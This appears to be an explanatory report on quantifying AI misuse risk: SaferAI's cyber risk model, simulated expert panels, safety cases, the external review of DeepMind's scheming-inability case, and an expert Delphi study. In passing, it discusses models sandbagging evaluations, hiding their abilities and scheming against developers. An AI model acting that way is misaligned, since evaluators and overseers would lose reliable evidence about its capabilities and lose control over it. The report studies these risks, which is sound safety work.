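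The wording was more careful than in the pilot. An AI model "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten, and it usually fails at anything harder. The experts were to consider what else such a model could probably do and to assume that criminals had unrestricted access to it.

The researchers then turned each answer into a probability distribution. For probabilities they used the beta distribution, which cannot go below 0% or above 100%. For quantities such as the number of attackers they used the PERT distribution, whose mean is

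mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. Suppose an expert thinks a successful attack most likely costs $100,000, but might cost as little as $80,000 or as much as $300,000. If these are absolute limits, the mean is $130,000. The long upper range raises the expected damage above the expert's best guess. (In practice the researchers adjust the limits to fit the expert's stated confidence.)

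The final step is a Monte Carlo simulation, like the one used on Montserrat. Each run picks one of the nine experts at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Thousands of runs together show how much damage the panel as a whole expects and how uncertain that estimate is.

It matters that every value in a run comes from the same expert. The following figures are invented for illustration and represent each expert's answers as single averages.

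| Factor | Without AI | Cautious expert | Worried expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| Chance of spreading through the network, once in | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of extorting money, once spread | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$2 million** | **$2.5 million** | **$48 million** |

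The worried expert's individual answers are between one and two times the baseline, but the total is 24 times the baseline total. If the computer draws one expert at a time and uses all of that expert's answers, the average is about $25 million. If it chose an expert at random for each factor separately, the average would be only about $14 million, because it would rarely combine all the worried expert's high values. A developer that had promised to act at $20 million would act under the first procedure but not the second.

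Drawing one expert at a time is better because it keeps each person's estimates together. But it amounts to taking the mean of the experts' totals, and for rare events one high estimate can dominate that mean. Here 95% of the $25 million comes from one person, and neither expert's own total is close to $25 million. A decision-maker would learn more from seeing the two totals separately.

The simulation also leaves out some connections between factors. For instance, if attacks succeed more often, more criminals will presumably attempt them. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a modeller defends treating such factors as independent, arguing that experts would otherwise have to estimate the strength of every connection, and that it isn't clear this would improve the result.

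### What the experts and the risk model found

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts they make and the damage they cause also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no fixed limit. Better tests of AI models can improve the estimates of whether an attack succeeds, but they may not resolve the largest disagreements, which were about how many people would attack and how much damage they would do.

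Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the others' disagreement seriously. The correlation between the two varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave an estimate a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability. In a panel of nine, slips like these can noticeably change the result.

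For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the experts with language models. By these estimates, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. Systems that saturated both benchmarks would increase it considerably more. No single factor explained the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important one.

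In the remaining two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, AI appeared to *reduce* the damage. One explanation from the simulated experts was that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues identify another cause, which has little to do with AI. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. In the earlier example, a most likely cost of $100,000 with a long upper range had a mean of $130,000. If a simulated expert raises the most likely cost to $105,000 but gives a range of $95,000 to $115,000, the mean falls by $25,000 to $105,000, even though the expert expected the cost to rise.

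The same effect could have reduced the apparent uplift in the seven other scenarios, so the "seven out of nine" result partly reflects the estimators. The distortion is larger where the baseline range is more lopsided, so it can also change the ranking of scenarios, which makes comparisons between them less reliable.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at present, though they think the results can help with setting priorities. Several omissions support that advice:

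- The risk model assumes that attackers have got past any safeguards on the AI model. A developer would have to multiply the result by the chance that they do.
- It does not include defenders' response, such as using AI themselves.
- It compares a world in which every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI with one in which none does. Like the biology forecasts, it doesn't isolate the effect of one developer's model.
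- Nine scenarios do not add up to the total risk from cyberattacks.
- The experts estimated average damage, which is hard to do when a few extreme attacks may account for much of the total.

If weak tools or sandbagging cause evaluators to underestimate an AI model's capabilities, every factor in every scenario will be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure would outweigh every other number in the calculation if they included it.

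### Simulated experts

The panel of nine took weeks or months to produce estimates for one scenario. SaferAI therefore wrote descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each of them. SaferAI asked for only one round of estimates, since a second had made little difference in early trials. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible ones.

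Human and simulated experts both estimated the small-company ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the model multiplies the quantities together. If all three were 70% lower, the expected damage would be about 37 times lower, even with identical probabilities. The actual gaps varied, but the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one.

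The simulated experts were also less uncertain. As the imagined AI model became more capable, the human panel gave more weight to extreme outcomes, while the simulated panel showed no clear pattern. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI model, although they had been told that it could do everything the weaker one could.

Underestimating risk and giving too narrow a range are bad errors to combine in a safety decision, because together they will keep a developer below its threshold and give it little reason to look again. The human panel may have been too pessimistic, though, and the comparison doesn't show which panel was closer to the truth.

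### Scalable Delphi

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) is a more thorough attempt to replace the panel with language models. (Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's full risk model.) Its panel usually has five simulated experts with different backgrounds, who go through two Delphi rounds with another language model as facilitator. Repeating SaferAI's ransomware study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11.

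Nobody knows the true risk, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panel on benchmark scores, where they could check its answers. They removed one score from a cybersecurity benchmark's published results and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining scores and a description of the AI system. They did this for every score on three benchmarks, using GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other scores would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

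This ability is real but limited. When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22, so the panel was mostly using its knowledge of which AI systems are stronger. The panel was also overconfident, since its plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The simulated experts answered only once in this test, without feedback, so it provides no evidence that the Delphi rounds help.

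The second test repeated studies that human experts had already done. In SaferAI's pilot, estimates from the panel built on GPT-5.1 differed from Group A's by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by almost 17. The panel built on Claude Opus 4.1 differed from Group A by about 13 points, and its estimates were generally higher. GPT-5.1's panel agreed closely only with Group A, which thought puzzles were informative, and therefore disagreed with the group that did not.

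In the ransomware study, the simulated panels' probability estimates were close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities at the hardest benchmark level were not. The table shows each panel's median after the second round. The last row is the product of the two medians, which gives a rough idea of the effect on total risk.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
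| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two simulated panels' estimates differ by a factor of 19, even though both panels had the same instructions and the same five imaginary specialists. Lorenz and Fritz found that the choice of language model affected the answers more than the choice of specialist. In the first round, different specialists on the same language model were 2.4 percentage points apart on average, while the same specialist on different language models was 4.8 points apart. After feedback, the gap between specialists shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between language models hardly changed. A panel of five that runs on one language model is therefore closer to one opinion than to five, and its agreement is little guide to how certain anyone should be.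 The researchers recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and the disagreement between language models.

Most of the simulated experts misread one question, which asked for the average ransom among victims who pay. Their worksheet stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000, but four of the five experts on each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. On the Claude panel, the one expert who had read the question correctly first answered $575,000. After seeing that the others were far lower, it cut its estimate to $275,000, which brought the panel closer to agreement on a wrong answer.

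Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the language models' intermediate reasoning, then reworded the question and ran it again. This time, all ten simulated experts gave initial estimates within 6% of $550,000. Reconvening a human panel would have been much harder, and the ease of rerunning a study is the best argument for the method. But this error was easy to notice because the answers fell below a known baseline and a human panel had answered the same question. A misunderstanding about a quantity with neither a baseline nor human estimates to compare against could go undetected.

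### Why agreement does not validate a risk estimate

Lorenz and Fritz treat their tests as conditions that any reliable estimator must meet. Failing them would be strong evidence against the method, but passing them doesn't show that the panel's risk estimates are correct, and Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that it does.

The benchmark test checks whether a language model can predict how AI systems perform on benchmarks. A risk estimate also requires knowing how that performance affects the criminals' chance of success, and Groups A and B disagreed about this. Even if both groups had predicted every Cybench score perfectly, they could still have disagreed about whether that chance was 38% or 72%.

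Agreement with human experts has a different weakness, because the human estimates are untested too. Language models have learned from the same reports and articles that experts read, so the two may make the same mistakes. The human forecasts of the biology trial were far too high, but a simulated panel that reproduced them exactly would have looked excellent until the result came in. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two methods cannot rule out both being wrong.

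They propose two better tests. One is to publish predictions before the results of cybersecurity uplift trials are known, as forecasters did for the biology trial. The other is to look for predicted changes in real attacks. For example, one of SaferAI's ransomware models implies that once AI systems saturate BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's files. The increase should be large enough for companies that track such groups to notice.

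Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. If attacks did not increase, the experts might have overestimated the effect of AI, but criminals might also have been slow to adopt it, or defenders might have improved. If attacks did increase, AI might not be the reason. A trial with a comparison group avoids most of these problems, but it cannot measure how many people will decide to become criminals.

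### When AI models outgrow the benchmark

The mapping from scores to risk is useful only while the benchmark still distinguishes between AI models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench in February 2025, and by the autumn Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% to 60%. At that pace, the leading models would have reached the maximum score in spring 2026. SaferAI's "state of the art" estimates describe the AI systems of October 2025, so a developer assessing a leading model now should probably start from the estimates for saturated benchmarks.

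For BountyBench, SaferAI set the October 2025 level at 12.5%, the best score for detecting flaws. In the results that Lorenz and Fritz collected, the best scores were 67.5% for exploiting flaws and 90% for repairing them. A developer could therefore place the AI systems of the time near the bottom of the scale or much higher, depending on which task it thinks matters most for an attack.

The mapping gives the same risk for an AI model at the top of the scale and for any stronger successor. The experts' highest estimates were for a model that can solve the hardest task but usually fails at anything harder. For a model that goes well beyond the benchmark, those estimates are at best a lower limit. They could also be too high for a model that gets a perfect score because its developer trained it on the benchmark's tasks, since it may lack the wider abilities the experts had in mind. The experts'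 estimates of quantities also varied most at the top of the scale, so the mapping is least precise for the most capable models.

The obvious remedy, a harder benchmark, would require new estimates because the old ones do not carry over. A panel of nine would have to produce another 450 estimates per round for the small-company ransomware scenario alone, and AI models might saturate the new benchmark within a year or two. A simulated panel could produce the estimates in an afternoon, but most of them would concern abilities beyond those people have already observed, where simulated panels differ most from human experts and from one another.

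## A safety case for cyber misuse and the confidence it earns

SaferAI's risk model can use only evidence that can be expressed as a factor and multiplied. Developers also have other evidence, such as a drill that tested how quickly they could take a model offline. A safety case can include both kinds of evidence. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aviation, railways and other industries have since adopted them.

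### From a test score to a claim about safety

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model does not add unacceptably to the harm from cyberattacks. The argument is that the model is too weak to help attackers much even without safeguards, which is known as an inability argument. The earlier *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketched the same approach for several dangers, with a red line for each dangerous capability and evidence that the model had not crossed it.

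The top claim in the template is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that directly, so Goemans and colleagues divide it into narrower sub-claims until evidence can support them:

1. Neither conventional nor novel cyberattacks pose an unacceptable risk.
2. For conventional attacks, the developer lists the easiest ways to do harm with the model. In one of them, a technical non-expert looks for flaws in critical infrastructure and exploits them. The sub-claim is that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
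3. Two sets of hacking puzzles stand in for finding flaws and exploiting them.
4. The model scores no higher on the puzzles than an apprentice would.

Only the last sub-claim rests on a test result. The others depend on the assumptions that the list of attacks is complete enough, that the puzzles predict real skill, and that the evaluators got the model to do its best. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to defend these assumptions largely with expert opinion and outside review.

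A developer can't test a model on an attack that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, it has to show instead that it monitors for them, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and can take the model offline quickly.

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Goemans and colleagues list eight, including that a developer may be reluctant to withdraw a profitable model. They do not attach a number to the top claim because they think a number would suggest a rigour that nobody can yet achieve. The drawback is that "unacceptable" has no fixed meaning, so two readers can agree about all the evidence and still disagree about the conclusion.

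An inability argument also stops working once models become capable enough. Goemans and colleagues suggest taking puzzles from Cybench, on which leading models improved quickly during 2025. If a model solves those puzzles, its developer would probably have to argue instead that its safeguards prevent misuse, or that the model reliably behaves well even though it could do harm.

### How small doubts add up

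Suppose a top claim depends on five sub-claims, and assessors are 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 77%

Each of the five sub-claims has a 5% chance of being false. If nobody knows how they depend on each other, the probability that all five are true could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is 75% if no two can be false together, because the chances of being false then add up to 25%. It is 95% if they can only all be false together, because the chance that any of them is false is then still 5%.

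When several claims must all be true, as they must here, a shared cause of failure strengthens the argument because there are fewer separate ways for it to fail. This differs from repeated tests of one claim, where overlap weakens the evidence.

Confidence in a safety case is also different from the risk. Suppose "acceptable" means a yearly chance of serious harm of at most 0.1%, and assessors are 95% confident that the model meets this limit. If they are wrong, the yearly chance of harm might be 5%. The overall chance could then be as high as 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.35%, with most of it coming from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

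### An attempt to measure confidence

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put a probability on part of the cyber template. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems. Its users first build an argument that states every assumption, then search for defeaters and try to resolve them, and finally decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. They estimate probabilities only for an argument that has passed the logical checks.

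They chose the part of the safety case claiming that a developer can detect a novel attack and take its model offline within seven days. They split this claim into three tasks. For each task, they gave one number for the confidence that the evidence justified and another for the confidence in something the evidence assumed, such as that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency.

| Task | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the assumption | Product |
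|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Take the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

A seventh number, 80%, was for the assumption that no time is lost between tasks. Multiplying all seven gives about 17%. Barrett and colleagues also used a more cautious method, which subtracts the sum of the doubts from 100%. The doubts here total 150%, so the method gives a lower limit of zero. They describe this method as assuming independence, but the limit holds however the claims depend on each other. The overall confidence can be at most 60%, the lowest of the seven numbers.

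Barrett and colleagues invented these inputs as an illustration, so the 17% is not an estimate for any real model. Their more important result is that all seven numbers would have to be about 99.3% for the total to reach 95%. A complete safety case would have many more parts, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence in predictions about attackers or about executives under pressure.

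Careful work can also lower the calculated confidence. A developer that forgot the assumption about delays would report 22% instead of 17%. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the result by hand to compensate, but the result then depends partly on the assessor. A better way to gain confidence is to find a second argument for the same claim. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is.

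### The language-model Delphi

Someone still has to estimate the probabilities at the bottom of the argument. Barrett and colleagues proposed a Delphi panel made up entirely of language models, though they used it only to estimate the probability that each of the eight defeaters would prove justified. Their panel had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, which played 40 kinds of expert. The copies answered in up to five rounds and saw a summary of the previous answers before each new round. The final estimate was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less.

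| Defeater | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Novel attacks do harm before monitoring catches them | 71% |
| Developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Serious attack methods stay secret, so developers overlook them | 69% |
| Evaluators choose tasks the model does badly on | 66% |
| Combined scores miss some of the model's real ability | 68% |
| Evaluators do not know about the latest ways to enhance a model | 62% |
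| Attackers have better data for training the model further | 73% |
| The model hides its abilities even when evaluators train it to reveal them | 19% |

If these estimates were right, there would be at most a 27% chance that none of the eight defeaters was justified, and about a 1 in 3,700 chance if the defeaters were independent. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to fix most of the problems, so the figures apply to an unfinished template.

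The estimates are also hard to trust. Seven lie between 62% and 73%, so the panel barely distinguished between very different problems. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, with a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points, but that shows only that the same language model gives consistent answers. Giving more weight to steady answers has the same weakness, because a copy of the model that never changes its answer may be ignoring the feedback.

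Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the language model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, who had more recent information. However, its forecasts were less extreme, and good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. The Metaculus questions also had known outcomes, which the eight defeaters do not.

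### Which doubts to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues would start with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, then turn to those that might force a major redesign. They rank the rest by a score:

priority = (probability that the defeater is justified + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort

Each term can have a weight, but all weights are 1 in the example. One defeater, that novel attacks often go unnoticed for weeks, had a probability of 0.75 and an effort of 0.6. Refuting it would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to 25%, a gain of 0.08, giving it a score of 1.38. The other defeater, that managers would ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure, scored 0.85. These inputs were invented too.

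With equal weights, the score mostly reflects probability. A trivial defeater with a probability of 0.9, a gain of only 0.01 and the same effort as the first would score 1.52 and rank above both. Barrett and colleagues noticed that the gains were much smaller than the probabilities and advised teams to test how the weights affect the ranking.

They concluded that the final probability is useful for comparing versions of an argument but not for deciding whether a model is safe enough. They also cite interviews with 19 practitioners elsewhere, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence methods and only one had a positive view.

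The process was more useful than the number. It exposed the assumption about delays, and the doubt about managers led to the practical suggestion that an independent authority should oversee shutdown decisions. It also showed that better arithmetic cannot satisfy Assurance 2.0's requirement to assess the risk that monitoring will miss a novel attack, because nobody can say how much damage an unknown kind of attack would do.

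### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the practice behind it. They object mainly that AI safety cases usually begin when the model is finished. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its hazards throughout its design, and test flights confirm only part of that. A comparable case for an AI model would cover what the developer removed from the training data, how it dealt with each known hazard and who accepted the remaining risk. The developer would maintain the case until it retired the model.

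They also find a fault in the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues support their claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, but don't argue why that evidence is enough. The 2025 paper partly fixes this with its sub-claims and assumptions about the seven-day response.

Goemans and colleagues limited their template to deployment decisions and called it a proof of concept, while accepting that earlier decisions matter too. Depending on late tests also makes practical sense because AI developers often cannot predict which abilities training will produce, whereas an engineer can calculate how a design change will affect an engine. That justifies giving tests more weight, but not leaving out other evidence. Evidence about training is particularly valuable if a model may be sandbagging, because it does not depend on how the model behaves in a test.

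### Arguments that collect only good news

A developer writing a safety case wants to show that its model is safe, so it may look mainly for supporting evidence. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the document only serves to approve a decision already made. Greenblatt, a critic they discuss, thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires gathering evidence about risk throughout development.

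Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing opponents to challenge a safety case, as a court does. The people who write the case argue that the system is safe, and others inside and outside the company try to prove them wrong. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review which found that a missile defence system could launch by accident. One participant thought the reviewers had succeeded partly because they were not strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

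Language models create a newer version of the problem because they can write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers show that they can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The researchers designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone.

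### What outsiders found in a real safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining it and described their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped create, so their favourable view of it is not independent.

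Google DeepMind had argued that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops anyone less stealthy. The reviewers looked for counter-examples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither involved stealth. The Knight Capital loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers counted as severe, but the CrowdStrike failure alone casts doubt on the premise.

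They also judged the test results to be moderate evidence that the model lacked high-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real use. They gave no probabilities because the tests overlapped and any likelihoods would have been highly subjective.

If Google DeepMind had published only a risk estimate of, say, 0.1%, outsiders could have compared it with a threshold and with other estimates. With the expert panel's answers, they could also have repeated the calculation. But they would have had no premise to test against the CrowdStrike failure. Because Google DeepMind published its argument and its tests, readers can find the step that fails and rerun the tests, though they still have no standard for how many weak steps are too many.

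The argument also lacked information the reviewers needed. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on Gemini 2.5's release or had written it only as research. They assessed it by the standards of a release decision anyway and found that it fell short.

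## The 272-expert Delphi study and the dispute over AI risk probabilities

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case gave no probabilities because they thought the numbers would be too subjective, but other researchers have asked experts for them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years. The team ran three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. Critics argue that some such probabilities are too unreliable to guide public policy.

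### Who answered

The researchers emailed people from a list of authors and conference attendees and asked participants to suggest colleagues. They invited 826 people in these two ways, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. They also posted a form for volunteers and approached professional networks. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The panel came from 37 countries, but 79% of its members were from Europe or North America. Only nine worked for companies that build the most capable models.

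Each expert estimated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about the risks they study. Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than those who don't.

### What counted as a catastrophe

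Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than 1 million deaths, costs of more than $100 billion, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

These outcomes are hard to treat as equal. Equating a million deaths with a loss of $100 billion values each life at $100,000. One level down, the study's severity scale groups up to 1 million deaths with a privacy breach affecting more than 1 million people. Saeri and colleagues concede that lasting authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths. An expert who gives a risk a 13% chance of catastrophe may be thinking of a financial loss or of mass death, and readers can't tell which from the number.

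The experts answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risk. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The researchers kept the second description short to avoid steering the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

### What the experts estimated

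Under business as usual, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it was still at least 5% for all 24 and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. The table gives some of the highest estimates.

| Risk | Experts | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
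| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are means, so a minority of worried experts may have raised them. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level. The researchers treat 10% as a convenient reference point, and small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. False information, for example, averaged 12.8%, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 18.1%.

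It is tempting to conclude that at least one catastrophe is very likely by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against this because they did not ask about the combined probability, and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If the catastrophes could only happen together, the combined chance would be no higher than the chance of any one of them. The categories also overlap, so one event could appear in the results twice. For example, a biological weapon made with AI's help could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

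### What three rounds changed

Between rounds, the experts saw charts of one another's ratings and read anonymous comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. The paper doesn't report how far the estimates moved, although the researchers have published their data. Without the first-round spread, readers can't tell how much of the final agreement existed from the start. If the 58 people who dropped out held different views from the rest, their leaving could also make it look as if the experts had converged. The survey filled in each person's previous answers in advance, which saved time but made it easier to leave them unchanged.

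In the written comments, one expert gave governments and regulators more responsibility after further reflection. Another rejected the panel's majority view that model developers are mainly responsible for security flaws, arguing that the flaws lie in the systems built around a model.

The panel agreed more about who is vulnerable and who is responsible. The experts considered users and the public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose models. Saeri and colleagues point out that better evidence could settle some disputes about vulnerability, whereas disputes about responsibility are mostly about values. A further Delphi round would not resolve these disputes about values.

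### Setting priorities and judging a model

The study is meant to help set priorities. Peter Slattery, a co-author, told MIT Sloan that a key aim was to work out "who needs to do what differently". A government could use the results to check whether its spending matches what experts worry about. A developer that tests its models only for biological and cyber misuse would learn that experts consider concentration of power almost as serious.

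The top five risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point severity scale, so their exact order means little. The researchers also did not ask how well particular measures would work or what they would cost. A moderate risk that is cheap to reduce may deserve money before a larger one that nobody knows how to reduce.

A developer can't use the results to decide whether to release a particular model. They describe all the AI in the world over five years, so the 12% for dangerous capabilities is the same whether the developer is about to release a translation tool or the most capable model ever built. The results also don't show how much of the risk comes from AI. In a comment on Slattery's forum post about the study, Vasco Grilo asked how different the probabilities would be if they covered every cause of such catastrophes. If experts would have given a $100 billion cyber disaster a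 15% chance without AI, the study's 21% would be much less alarming.

Estimates also depend heavily on the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's biology survey, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a man-made epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028, or about 1.5% over five years at a constant rate. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks covers many more kinds of event and is a mean, not a median. The two figures may therefore be compatible, but they give very different impressions of the danger when read alone.

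Saeri and colleagues say that their estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. That is reassuring for a list of priorities, but less so for their claim that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, because a factor of ten separates 10% from 1%.

### The case against existential-risk probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to a narrower kind of estimate, the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In 2024 they published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, and they reissued the essay with a new preface in 2026. They argue that a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI extinction risk.

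The first way to support a probability estimate is to point to similar past events, known as a reference class. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk because they have records of many similar drivers. No such record exists for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution, but neither provides much evidence about whether people could lose control of a highly capable AI system.

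Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impact frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have observed. Nobody has an equivalent law for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it.

The last is to ask for trust on the basis of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record of forecasting elections doesn't show that someone can forecast extinction, and that ordinary scoring barely penalises people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does too unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, each forecaster would need to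 make about a trillion forecasts before F had a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

That number is so large partly because F and G answer different questions, and luck in which questions each gets outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. If all the questions concerned events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A tournament could ask that many questions about rare accidents or bankruptcies, which would show who exaggerates rare risks in general but not who is right about AI. The lack of a reference class is therefore a more serious problem than the scoring rule.

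Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Stating a vague fear as a number can give it more authority than it deserves. It is also unclear what such a number means. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for example, put the risk at 15% and called herself an optimist.

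### What they would keep

Their objection does not apply to most of the methods in this field. In the 2026 preface, Narayanan and Kapoor write that numerical forecasts are generally good. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts about AI, and considers it extremely valuable. In the essay, he and Kapoor recommend forecasting milestones, such as benchmark results and effects on jobs, because those forecasts can build a track record.

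Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their objection to the use of forecasts in public policy. They don't think a guess is enough to restrict what people may do, because a government has to justify restrictions to those who reasonably disagree. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A developer's decision to release a model falls between the two, because the company makes it privately but the public bears much of the risk.

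Some of these criticisms do not apply to the 272-expert study. Experts can draw on past cyberattacks and financial losses, and the researchers published the panel's reasons. But the panel had no shared model for turning those reasons into 12% or 21%, and its members disagreed more about the least familiar risks, such as AI pursuing its own goals.

### Replies to the objection

In a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or would make the risk worse. They want governments to choose policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Englander asked why those policies should not also have to do more good than harm if the risk is high.

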